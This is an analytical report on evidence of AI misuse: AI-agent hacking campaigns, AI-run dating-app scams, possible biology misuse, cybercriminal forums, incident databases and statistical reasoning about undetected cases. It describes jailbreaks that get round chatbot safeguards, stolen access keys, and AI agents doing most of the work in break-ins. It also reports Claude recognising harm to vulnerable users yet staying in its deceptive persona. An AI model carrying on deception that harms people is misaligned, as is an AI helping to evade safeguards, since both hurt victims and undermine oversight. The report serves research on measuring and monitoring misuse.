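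Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

A fourth case is hard to place in any order of offenders. Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha ran an espionage operation against roughly 50 organisations. At least two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. Their AI agents found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic concluded that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

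A shortage of skilled labour used to limit hacking, and these cases suggest that AI can now supply much of that labour. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so how autonomously the AI acts is a poor measure of an operation's harm.

Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, but it did not compare these hackers with similar ones who had no AI. Its statement that such campaigns would previously have needed teams is the opinion of experienced investigators, not a measurement. Google's count of zero-day flaws under attack also suggests that AI is helping attackers. Otto reported 22 in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. But that is only one month's figure, and defenders with AI may be getting better at noticing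 such attacks. A lot of the new attack code is also useless. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used for websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

Anthropic wrote that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, but some involved new flaws. The activist exploited an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the Changsha group found unknown flaws in a major security product. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team, said that most attackers were going after known problems "with much greater speed and scale", as Matthews reported.

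People now also steal access to AI. This fits the life-cycle theory better than most misuse does, because that theory explains why people steal products. A thief can sell a stolen access key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activist used only stolen keys for a month. According to Matthews, some companies faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day. OpenAI's 2019 list of misuses did not include stealing access, which would have made little sense for GPT-2 because it was free to download.

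### Scams

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a scam into three steps: the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up an emotion such as love or fear) and the sting (taking the money). Scammers worked this way long before AI, and OpenAI has found them using ChatGPT at every step.

One network, probably based in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia who were interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers then took over on Telegram, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed each man to pay for a series of "missions". They also used ChatGPT to produce daily reports that gave a "kill" value for each victim, meaning the amount they hoped to take in a final payment.

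Those reports suggest that the network was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify the figures, and a scammer reporting to a boss has a reason to exaggerate, as the Russian propagandists in Latin America did.

The fraud case in Anthropic's September 2026 report was larger. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were personas generated by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep talking. The studio hired real people for video calls and other checks that Claude could not pass.

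Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. Writing that many by hand would have taken about 210 people, each working eight hours every day at 100 messages an hour. This saved the studio substantial labour, but Anthropic saw no new technique in it. In 2025, Anthropic had already found a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers.

OpenAI thought that targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded to the Indonesian scheme, and that a scammer's choice of distribution method mattered however much AI they used. Better writing did not seem to decide which scams succeeded. Scams in these reports have therefore grown in scale but changed little in kind. Distribution seems to limit fraud as it does influence operations, though scammers can get around this by paying for advertising.

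### Biology

Anthropic published five cases of possible biological misuse in September 2026. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions involved, and it withheld most technical details.

Two cases involved grant applications for virus research. Anthropic's automated filter blocked requests for help with the first application, but Claude drafted the entire second one in about an hour. Another researcher spent weeks using older, weaker Claude models for work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, in projects largely presented as searches for medicines.

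Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim that any of them meant harm. If misuse means deliberate harm, deception or exploitation, the only misuse anyone has shown here is the deception used to get access. Anthropic was worried by the subject matter, the links to state or military institutions and the users' efforts to hide who they were. But scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve have to hide their location to use Claude for any work.

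A secret weapons programme could look equally innocent. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Someone who openly asks for help with a weapon is probably an amateur, so a filter for stated bad intentions will mostly catch amateurs. This is a reason to expect any evidence of sophisticated biological misuse to be ambiguous.

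Anthropic did not present the five cases as a sign of an imminent threat. It also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, which gives some idea of how selective the five cases are.

| | Hacking | Scams | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of intent | Break-ins and stolen data | Scammers' own messages and reports | Subject, institution and concealment |
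| Evidence of harm | Stolen data, some of it confirmed by victims | Mostly scammers' own figures | None reported |
| What AI supplied | Skilled labour | Conversation and translation in bulk | Writing, analysis and planning |
| Likely remaining bottleneck | Turning access into money or intelligence | Reaching victims and collecting payments | Laboratory skill, materials and testing |

Biological cases come last in the series, but such work may have begun earlier. Anthropic tested its 2025 models and found them well short of being able to meaningfully help an expert do dangerous research, so it had less reason to search for cases. The company can no longer give that assurance about its newest models. Its first biological cases therefore appeared when the models had improved and the company also had more reason to look.

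### How a case gets into a report

A misuse has to pass through five steps before the public reads about it:

1. An automated system flags an account, or someone outside the company sends a tip. Anthropic started investigating the Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner.
2. Investigators examine what the account did and look for others connected to it.
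3. They try to work out who is responsible.
4. The company bans the accounts and usually shares what it knows with other companies or the authorities.
5. Staff choose which cases to publish.

At each step, some offenders are more likely to be caught than others. Automated systems are better at catching people who resemble earlier offenders, and careless people are easier to investigate. For example, an Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server. These details helped Google disrupt the whole campaign.

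Attribution often depends on small clues. OpenAI judged that the staff of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy were in mainland China because they wrote in simplified Chinese and were mostly active during mainland business hours. Google called the operators of exploit_agent Russian-speaking because of comments in their code, but did not name a group or a state. A careful operator could fake either clue. Attribution is also easier when investigators already know the group, which may be one reason famous state hackers appear so often in these reports.

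The choice of which cases to publish has the largest effect. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make tools for attacks. The September 2026 report names six hacking groups for a partly overlapping period. One group can hold many accounts, so the two numbers do not give the exact share of accounts that were written up, but most of the banned accounts plainly never appeared in a published case.

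In that report, Anthropic gave hacking 37 pages and scams only four. Victims in the United States reported losing about $3 billion to business email fraud alone in 2025, so the page counts are a poor measure of how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases.

Publishing only the most novel cases can seem to show a trend even if typical offenders never change. Suppose 100 hackers used AI in 2024 and 10,000 did in 2026, with the same distribution of skill. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of the 100 would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the 10,000 about 3.9. A company that published only its most impressive case each year would report a big advance, although the average hacker had not improved. This selection effect cannot explain the whole shift towards autonomous attacks, since the models did gain new abilities,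 but it could make the shift look faster and more widespread than it was.

### What the companies cannot see

Companies cannot monitor models that people run on their own computers. APT28's malware used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through an outside hosting service. Google knew about it because its investigators study malware as well as Gemini accounts. The gap looks bigger in OpenAI's case from Chinese law enforcement, where the user's status reports suggested that the campaign against Japan's prime minister had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned only from the same reports that the wider programme used AI models, particularly Chinese ones, installed on its own computers.

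Offenders also divide their work among several companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. No single company could have seen the whole scheme from its own records. A company that sees only translation requests, for example, may wrongly conclude that AI gave the offender little help.

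AI companies usually can't track a text after it leaves the chatbot. Anthropic says that it can no longer see an influence operation directly once the operation goes live, and it then relies on public sources and data from other companies. Banks know more than AI companies about whether a scam victim paid, and a hacked company knows more about what the break-in cost.

The largest unknown is the operators nobody flags. Some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. A buyer working for Russian government and defence customers asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, as any purchasing clerk might. In the dating apps, no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. People who use stolen access keys are even harder to find because their requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name.

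Google and Microsoft can fill some of these gaps because they also investigate break-ins at other organisations. Google's reports use evidence from Mandiant, its incident response business, so they can cover attacks that used any company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic see more of what an offender was trying to do but less of what happened to the victim.

### Reasons for doubt

None of the companies has published the figures needed to calculate a rate of misuse from its cases: how many accounts it checked, how many it flagged, how many of those turned out to be innocent, and how many offenders it later found it had missed. Without these figures, a rise in published cases could reflect more misuse, more customers or more investigators. The count of 832 banned accounts is a useful start, but it has the same limitation.

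The companies can also profit from reporting misuse. Saying that an AI model can do most of the work of a break-in makes the model sound powerful, and a company can also sell protection against such attacks. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) both announced the threat and promoted the company's own security product. One of the seven harms in Anthropic's September report is distillation, which largely hurts Anthropic's own business, and the company accused Chinese competitors of it. The accusations may well be true, but they are also a commercial complaint in a report on public dangers.

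Ben Collier and Richard Clayton, two of the researchers who found cybercrime to be mostly boring, have examined why people so often describe attacks as "sophisticated". The word helps victims, who seem less careless if the attacker was brilliant. It also helps AI companies, because a sophisticated offender makes a failed safeguard easier to excuse and an investigation more impressive. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic said its investigators were looking for "sophisticated real world cases", so anyone who reads only the published cases will find sophistication in them.

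Companies also have reasons to underreport misuse. They may leave out the most embarrassing cases because they don't want to tell customers and regulators that their product helped a criminal rob a hospital. Outsiders cannot tell whether this incentive is stronger than the incentive to exaggerate. The early reports suggest that companies don't simply hype the threat, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Google spent a year playing down what hackers had gained from AI.

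Outsiders can verify more of the companies' reports than before, but still not all of them. The National (2026) quoted an X user's complaint that Anthropic's statements "cannot be verified". A single post is weak evidence, but security researchers had raised a similar objection to the November 2025 espionage case, which Anthropic published without technical traces that other defenders could look for. In September 2026, Anthropic listed internet addresses and domains for several operations. Microsoft had independently described the Russian group's attack through hotel networks in July, and Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported on APT28's malware. OpenAI found people using ChatGPT to pose as lawyers in a scam that the FBI had warned the public about. The biological cases have no such outside support, and it is hard to see how they could get any while the names are withheld.

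The companies also reported failures that nobody could have forced them to disclose. Anthropic said that in some of the dating-app conversations, including ones where users mentioned serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. It also acknowledged that its biological filter let most of the toxin work through because the filter was designed for a different danger.

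Other sources cannot replace the companies' own view of how their models are used. A hospital whose patient records are stolen can describe the theft, but it usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the ransom note. A man in Jakarta who sends money to a woman who does not exist cannot learn that a chatbot prepared the daily report that listed his "kill" value.

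## Studies of offenders and of published incidents

Offenders discuss AI with one another, often on forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues used these conversations to study how far cybercriminals had adopted AI, drawing on CrimeBB, an archive of underground forums kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. The forums cover hacking, stolen accounts, cheating in video games, romance scams and ways to make money online with little effort, and much of the discussion is unrelated to crime.

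### How the forum study worked

The researchers searched for threads containing words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "prompt". They found 808,526 threads and kept the 97,895 that started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Some search words, such as "model", were very broad, so a matching thread was not necessarily about AI.

They then chose 3,203 threads to read closely. They took 300 at random and another 300 spread across the topics that a computer program had identified. They used an open-weight language model to find the other 2,603, which seemed to be about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Two researchers analysed the threads, and one of them also read more than 20,000 discussions.

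About 80% of the threads that the language model picked were relevant, and they were longer and more detailed than the rest. But they were overwhelmingly about AI-assisted coding, because the researchers had told the model to look for that. The other two samples contained far more common uses of AI that were entirely absent from the model's selection. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the model's selection alone would have been "wholly misleading". OpenAI had a similar problem when it built its early monitoring around political content and malware.

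### Who found AI useful

In 2023 and 2024 sellers advertised chatbots without safeguards, supposedly trained for crime. WormGPT was the best known, and the press and security companies gave these products a lot of attention. On the forums, people mostly asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had used such a chatbot to learn hacking or make a working tool. In 2024, people who said they had developed one of the products admitted that users could get everything it offered from ChatGPT with a well-known trick.

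Ordinary chatbots were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. These people used them to save time on routine code, often for a legitimate job or a hobby. Beginners could not tell which part of the code was wrong and did not know how to ask for a correction, and they could already get ready-made attack scripts on the forums. They also came to the forums for company and reputation, which a chatbot could not give them. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new security flaw.

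Members used AI most heavily in schemes that earn very little per attempt. They filled websites with machine-written articles to draw search traffic and earn advertising money. One explained how to copy a directory of local doctors and have a language model turn the entries into sentences, so that Google would not reject the pages for having too little content. Others sold machine-written e-books or ran social media bots. These schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and people still did much of the editing and account management by hand.

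AI was also part of the reason these members needed more pages. People were getting answers from chatbots and Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites, so each page earned less, and some spammers responded by producing more pages. AI thus worsened saturation, the last of the six factors in the entrepreneurship model of cybercrime.

Romance fraud changed in a similar way. In early 2025 one member described answering messages in a cloned voice and, if someone wanted more proof, using a live deepfake on a video call. Others complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead, or had become suspicious of anything that looked automated. Some went back to fewer, more personal conversations and charged more for them.

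In the second quarter of 2023, about two and a half years before Grok produced such pictures on request, a member was selling fake nude pictures of any woman for $1 each or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices as a rough measure of how well safeguards work, because people have little reason to pay for what a popular chatbot does for free.

### Safeguards as a running cost

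At first, members had some success getting around the safeguards on mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some turned to running open-weight models on their own computers, where a method keeps working because nobody updates the model. They found these models slower and generally much worse.

Hughes and colleagues found compelling evidence that safeguards help even when people can get round them, though they had expected to be more critical. Someone who needs a new method every week cannot easily build a large business that depends on getting round safeguards, because the switching cost in the earlier inequality recurs with each new method. However, this evidence comes mostly from people who were complaining, and anyone with a reliable method had a good reason not to post it.

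### The same forums seven months later

The researchers originally planned to end the study at the end of 2025, but later added threads up to 10 July 2026. They could therefore assess the same forums twice, about seven months apart. Few other studies test early monitoring so directly.

| | To December 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI coding tools | Patchy, with much scepticism | Wide, especially of Claude |
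| Who benefited | Mostly people who could already program | Still mostly skilled people, with many complaints from novices |
| Typical work | Routine code, error checking, bulk text | Complete software projects, administration, bots |
| Getting round safeguards | Methods soon stopped working | Methods became more elaborate |
| Effect on income | Small gains, falling returns from website spam | Falling prices for software, and finished projects that made no money |
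| Major disruption of hacking | No evidence | No evidence |

Cybercriminals' use of AI coding tools grew within weeks of December 2025, so a conclusion that month that they had little use for the tools would soon have been wrong. Software companies were adopting new Claude models on a large scale at the same time. This supports the idea that misuse was delayed because many offenders had tried earlier tools, found them disappointing, and started using them widely only once they improved.

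But wide adoption did not turn beginners into capable hackers, at least on these forums. The first round of monitoring gave a poor indication of how much members would use AI, though a better one of who would benefit. By mid-2026 AI-assisted coding had become normal among members, so it gave them little advantage over one another. Some members combined income from fraud with low-paid manual work.

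The researchers also narrowed their main conclusion. They were confident that AI had not caused major disruption to cybercrime as a whole up to the end of 2025. For the period to mid-2026, they made that claim only about the "hacking" side of cybercrime, and said that AI was playing a far larger part in routine work such as writing phishing messages and running bots.

In the second round, the researchers read 575 threads closely, including up to 548 that a language model had labelled as being about AI coding. They had already shown that choosing threads this way exaggerates the importance of coding, so the new sample probably made adoption look wider than it was.

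The number of matching threads rose sharply. The larger collection contained 175,290 threads, 77,395 more than the first. If the researchers gathered both collections in the same way, the monthly number rose from about 2,600 to about 11,000. But the search words also matched complaints about AI taking programmers' jobs, and the archive may have grown.

Declines in discussion are no easier to interpret. Discussion of writing articles with AI peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then steadily declined. Hughes and colleagues think this may reflect success, because members shared their methods early on and had less to discuss once the methods worked. Discussion of crime chatbots also declined, but the researchers took that as a sign of failure because hardly anyone had reported good results. They could tell the difference because they had read the threads. OpenAI's researchers saw a similar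 decline in discussion of misusing GPT-2, but they could not have determined from a simple count whether people had given up or settled into a routine.

### Gangs and states

Public forums reveal little about professional gangs or intelligence services, and some open communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. Forum members who discussed deepfake fraud against companies were mostly speculating or reacting to the news. Hughes and colleagues inferred that such fraud was probably confined to more professional operations.

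In the second half of 2025, when forum members were still doubtful about AI coding, company threat reports described an extortionist and a Chinese state group using Claude to break into organisations. The reports and the forum study concern different offenders, so they don't contradict each other. But together they show that "cybercriminals are barely using AI" could be a fair description of thousands of people and still leave out the most dangerous ones.

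The researchers argue that successful uses of AI are unlikely to stay hidden, because useful methods spread. If AI were transforming cybercrime, they would expect somebody to be selling tools, guides or services based on it, as happened with earlier methods. This argument is good for techniques worth selling to hundreds of beginners. It is weaker for a gang that earns more by keeping a technique to itself, and it hardly applies to an intelligence service.

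### Misuse in the news

News reports can cover offenders who never post on a forum or use a monitored chatbot. For *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) gathered 191 cases the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or Google's Jigsaw unit. They used a monitoring tool, similar to commercial ones, that collects material from millions of social media posts, blogs and news sites, and also searched news sites and blogs by hand. After duplicates and irrelevant cases were removed, two researchers read each report and recorded the tactics and, where possible, the goal.

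| Goal | Times recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 66 | 26.5% |
| Making money from products, services or advertising | 51 | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research demonstrations | 37 | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
| Gaining a wider audience | 9 | 3.6% |
| Everything else, including three for cyberattacks | 25 | 10.0% |

The numbers add up to 249 because the researchers counted each tactic separately, so a case that combined a cloned voice with fake accounts counts twice. Impersonating a real person was the most common tactic, at about 22%. Producing or spreading material in bulk made up 13%, and faking evidence 12%.

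Most cases needed very little technical skill. In nearly nine out of ten, people used ordinary features of an AI system, such as image generation or voice cloning. Almost all attacks on the AI systems themselves were demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two exceptions: a tool that artists used to stop companies training on their pictures, and an uncensored chatbot.

Political uses were the largest group in these figures, but many were not high-end misuse, so this may not contradict the idea that spam and scams come first. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff invented favourable news stories for her campaign website, and an Argentine presidential candidate's staff made pictures of him as a soldier. The researchers also included politicians who used AI to speak to voters in other languages in their own cloned voice. The researchers worried that voters might not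 know about the AI, but whether this counts as deliberate deception depends on what the campaign disclosed.

News coverage also favours political cases. A fake recording of a party leader is more likely to be reported than another thousand pages of website spam. Misuse is also reported as an AI incident only if someone notices it and recognises that AI was involved. Marchal and colleagues acknowledged that journalists prefer sensational cases and those that directly affect what people see and hear. They expected the news to miss uses such as disguising malicious code, which companies may keep private. They proposed an anonymous system for sharing incidents, like one used in American aviation.

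The same bias affects the finding about skill. Obvious fakes are easier to report than careful ones, so a collection of news stories would contain mostly crude cases even if skilled misuse were fairly common. The finding is good evidence that unskilled people could already do harm in 2023, but it cannot show how rare skilled misuse was.

Sexual images of adults and children made up about 12% of the tactics recorded in the news collection, while 96% of the videos in the 2019 deepfake audit were pornographic. The technology changed between the two studies, but the larger difference is in what they counted. A website with thousands of pornographic videos adds thousands to an audit of videos and perhaps one case to a collection of news stories.

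### Before and after ChatGPT

Another approach is to check whether total online crime rose when AI became widely available. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, compared reports made to two websites before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. System administrators use AbuseIPDB to report the internet addresses of computers involved in attacks or spam, and people use Chainabuse to report cryptocurrency scams.

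Luu and Samuel fitted this equation to the weekly number of reports, Y:

Y = a + bT + cD + dP + error

T is the number of weeks since the data began. D is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, and P is the number of weeks since the release. So b is the trend before the release, c is any jump at the release, and d is any change in the trend after it.

| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
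| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Reports collected | 464 million | 281,115 |
| Trend before release, per week (b) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at release (c) | +1.12 million | +722 |
| Change in trend afterwards, per week (d) | −16,670, possibly chance | +10.2 |

The jump was about a quarter of the level expected that week from the earlier trend on AbuseIPDB, and about three-quarters on Chainabuse. Neither jump is likely to be random variation around a straight-line trend. When Luu and Samuel allowed for Bitcoin's price and the similarity between consecutive weeks, the Chainabuse jump was still about 700 reports a week, but the plausible range widened to 58–1,342. With these adjustments, the faster growth afterwards could have been chance.

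Reports increased at around this time, but this is poor evidence that ChatGPT was the cause. Chainabuse had only opened on 18 May 2022, according to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022), and the number of reports would probably have grown as more people heard about the site, even if the number of scams had stayed the same. The reports dated 2021 must have come from elsewhere or arrived later.

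The site's contents were changing too. On 11 October 2023, the day after the study's data end, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had acquired a rival, Bitcoinabuse.com, and combined the two sites' past reports. The line fitted to the Chainabuse data adds up to about 164,000 reports, far fewer than the study's total of 281,115, which is another reason to be careful with the weekly figures.

Other events happened close to ChatGPT's release. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, had gone bankrupt less than three weeks earlier, which left many customers desperate to recover their money and gave scammers an opportunity. Much of the reporting on AbuseIPDB can be automatic, so a few large new users could add many reports even if the number of attacks did not change.

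The timing is also suspicious, because a sudden jump would mean that offenders started using ChatGPT almost immediately. Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of bypassing safeguards took a few months to grow. The rise may have been gradual over those months and look like a jump only because of the equation used. People could also use a powerful language model before November 2022, as GPT-3 had been available since 2020.

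A control series would help to separate these causes. Researchers could check whether reports of a kind of abuse that chatbots don't make easier also jumped on the same site. If so, the likely cause would be the site or its users. Luu and Samuel note that a control series can rule out other explanations, but they did not use one. They could also have tried the equation with other dates to see how often it shows a jump when nothing important happened. They advise caution about cause and effect, and their study is better treated as a reason for further research than as a measurement of ChatGPT's effect.

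### Incident databases

Several organisations now collect reports of harm from AI continuously, so one year can be compared with the next. The best known collection is the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, described as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. Booth wrote that the number of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. By October 2025, that year's count had passed the 2024 total.

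TechRound (2026) reported 346 incidents in 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes. Growth has continued since. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 additions from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July. The numbering implies 109 from February to April.

The mix of incidents has also changed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database's entries by type of risk. Malicious use of AI accounts for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 malicious cases, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. According to the repository, the share in that category rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by AI systems that weren't capable or reliable enough fell.

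Changes in reporting could explain at least part of this. The database's editors wrote in 2026 that deepfake scams were prominent in the news and therefore among the incidents they added. Atherton called impersonation for profit the largest and most repetitive theme of the winter's additions. The same fake investment advert can appear in many countries with a different trusted person in each. An editor who starts following the press in another language will find more of these adverts, even if scammers are no more active.

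By a rough calculation, a change in reporting could explain the whole rise in the malicious share only if malicious cases became more than three times as likely to enter the database, relative to other incidents. The 426 malicious cases were 35% of the total, so there were about 1,200 incidents. If 300 of those incidents were from 2025, the malicious share rose from about 28% in earlier years to 57% in 2025. The change in reporting would have to be large, but that is not impossible for a subject that went from a curiosity to a regular news story.

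A real increase in scams is also plausible, because tools for copying faces and voices became much better and cheaper over the same years, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents. However, the percentages are not a reliable measure of the size of the increase.

The news collection and the tracker cannot establish whether scams or propaganda came first, because they count different things. Marchal and colleagues counted tactics in the news collection and included some fairly harmless campaigning, while the tracker counts incidents and uses different categories. These differences may explain why the news collection for 2023 and early 2024 had more political cases than scams while fraud dominated the databases by 2025, the opposite of the usual claim that scams come first and propaganda later.

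A language model assigns the tracker's categories, which adds another source of error. In the forum study, the language model was fairly good at finding relevant threads but almost always put them in the wrong category. The tracker uses a different system and may do much better. An error rate that was constant from year to year would not create a trend by itself, but it could make one category look much larger than it is.

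Automatic monitors also count incidents inconsistently. OECD's *Cybercriminals Weaponize AI for Global Phishing and Deepfake Scams* (2026) is an entry based on a general news article about criminals' use of AI and Interpol's response. The software labelled the article an "AI Incident" because it described harm that had already happened. The entry covers an unknown number of crimes in many countries, while another entry may cover one fake video.

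The figures for recent years are also incomplete. One incident that editors added in the winter of 2025 to 2026 happened in 2020. A fake celebrity advert can enter a database within days, but an espionage campaign may take years to become public. If so, the fraud share for 2025 will fall by a still unknown amount as slower cases come to light.

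## What an absence of known cases can show

An incident database looks the same whether an espionage campaign went undiscovered or never took place. The absence of a recorded campaign is stronger evidence that none took place when someone would have been likely to notice and report one. A shop that counts its stock every night and finds nothing missing for a year has good reason to think that nobody is stealing from it. A shop that never counts its stock will also have no record of missing goods, but that isn't evidence that nobody is stealing.

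### Why silence needs a comparison

If a theory guarantees an event and the event does not happen, the theory is false. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that this rule does not extend to probabilities. If a theory made an event very likely and the event did not happen, he argues, it does not follow that the theory is probably false.

In an invented example, a platform's monitors catch 90% of influence operations, and a leaked document makes analysts 99% sure that a certain group ran one there last month. The monitors find nothing. Among 1,000 cases with equally strong leaked evidence, 990 would involve an operation, and the monitors would miss 99 of those. They would also find nothing in the 10 cases without an operation. An operation would therefore have taken place in 99 of the 109 cases where the monitors found nothing, so the analysts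 should still be 91% sure, even though the monitors would probably have caught an operation.

Sober also argues that an observation can favour one theory over another but cannot count for or against a theory on its own. Whether an absence of known cases is evidence of low risk therefore depends on the alternative being considered. The absence can favour "there is little misuse" over "there is a lot of misuse" without favouring the first over "the misuse has not started yet".

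### The rule of three

Surgeons have a similar problem when no one has yet died from a new procedure. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gives a simple rule for such cases. If none of n patients has had a complication, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. A surgeon who has treated 100 patients without a death can rule out a risk much above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

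The rule comes from asking how large the risk could be before a clean record became surprising. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives np ≈ 3

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend using the formula when there are more than 30 patients. They advise surgeons to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero or have not yet had a disaster of their own.

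The quantity np is the number of complications the surgeon should have expected to see, so the rule can also apply when nobody knows how many attempts there were, as with misuse of AI. If nobody has seen a case, the expected number of visible cases could still be as high as about three.

Suppose monitors catch 10% of influence operations, and half of those become public before the end of the year. The public then learns of 5% of operations that year, a share called visibility below. At that rate, 60 operations would produce three known cases on average, so a year without a known case is compatible with up to about 60 operations.

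| Visibility | Operations compatible with no known case |
|---|---|
| 80% | Up to about 4 |
| 50% | Up to about 6 |
| 10% | Up to about 30 |
| 5% | Up to about 60 |
| 1% | Up to about 300 |

Sixty is roughly the highest plausible number of operations, not the most likely one, because if there were 60, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. The visibility figures are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones until AI companies publish how many offenders they later found they had missed.

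The calculation assumes that monitors find each operation independently of the others, which is often wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that investigators know how to recognise a certain kind of operation. If they do, they find every one, and if they don't, they find none. Each operation still has a 10% chance of being found, but the chance of finding none is at least 90% whether there are five operations or 5,000. Finding none therefore sets no upper limit on the number of operations. Detecting AI-generated profile faces worked partly this way, because investigators could search for them in bulk once they noticed that the eyes were always in the same place.

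The rule in *If Nothing Goes Wrong* applies only when there are no known cases, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that it is no longer as simple once a case appears. With one case, the upper limit on the expected number of known cases is about 4.7. At 5% visibility, the first public case therefore raises the upper limit on operations from 60 to about 95.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that planning for the upper limit out of caution can backfire when people use the limit in further calculations, and recommends being candid instead, by using all the available information. For example, the upper limit in the table is highest where visibility is lowest, so a government that divided its budget according to upper limits would spend the most on the misuse it monitored worst, even if it had no other reason to expect that misuse.

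### A year of silence, with poor and good monitoring

Bayes' rule lets an analyst compare several explanations at once. The analyst gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by the chance of seeing no cases if that explanation is true, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Goldstein and Sastry's framework lacked such a rule, though Bayes' rule works only if the analyst can supply these probabilities.

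The table compares four explanations, each with a starting probability of 25%. The number of operations varies at random around the average, so the chance of seeing none is e to the power of minus the expected number of visible cases. The percentages are rounded.

| Explanation | Chance of no known case at 5% visibility | Probability afterwards | Chance of no known case at 80% visibility | Probability afterwards |
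|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation a year | 0.95 | 27% | 0.45 | 18% |
| Twelve operations a year | 0.55 | 16% | 0.00007 | Less than 0.01% |
| None yet, many later | 1 | 29% | 1 | 41% |
| None now or later | 1 | 29% | 1 | 41% |

With 5% visibility, a year with no known cases barely changes the analyst's estimate of how often misuse occurs. The analyst began by considering one operation a year and twelve equally likely, and now considers the lower rate less than twice as likely as the higher one. With 80% visibility, the lower rate becomes more than 6,000 times as likely. Better monitoring therefore makes it much easier to estimate how much misuse is occurring.

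An absence of known cases can't show whether there will be many later or none. Both explanations imply no cases this year, so they remain equally likely however good the monitoring is. Finding nothing with good monitoring even makes delayed misuse look more likely than before, because it lowers the probability that misuse has already begun. A company that improves its monitoring and still sees nothing has learned that its customers are probably not running many operations today, but not what they will do when a better model comes out.

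Several years without a known case are stronger evidence than one, even with poor monitoring. After five such years with monitoring that catches 5% of operations, the analyst should think one operation a year about 16 times as likely as twelve. But that calculation treats the five years as repetitions of the same experiment, which they are not if the models improve every few months. The absence of known cases involving GPT-2 in 2019 is weak evidence about the misuse of a model that can work through a stranger's network unattended.

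### How long discovery takes

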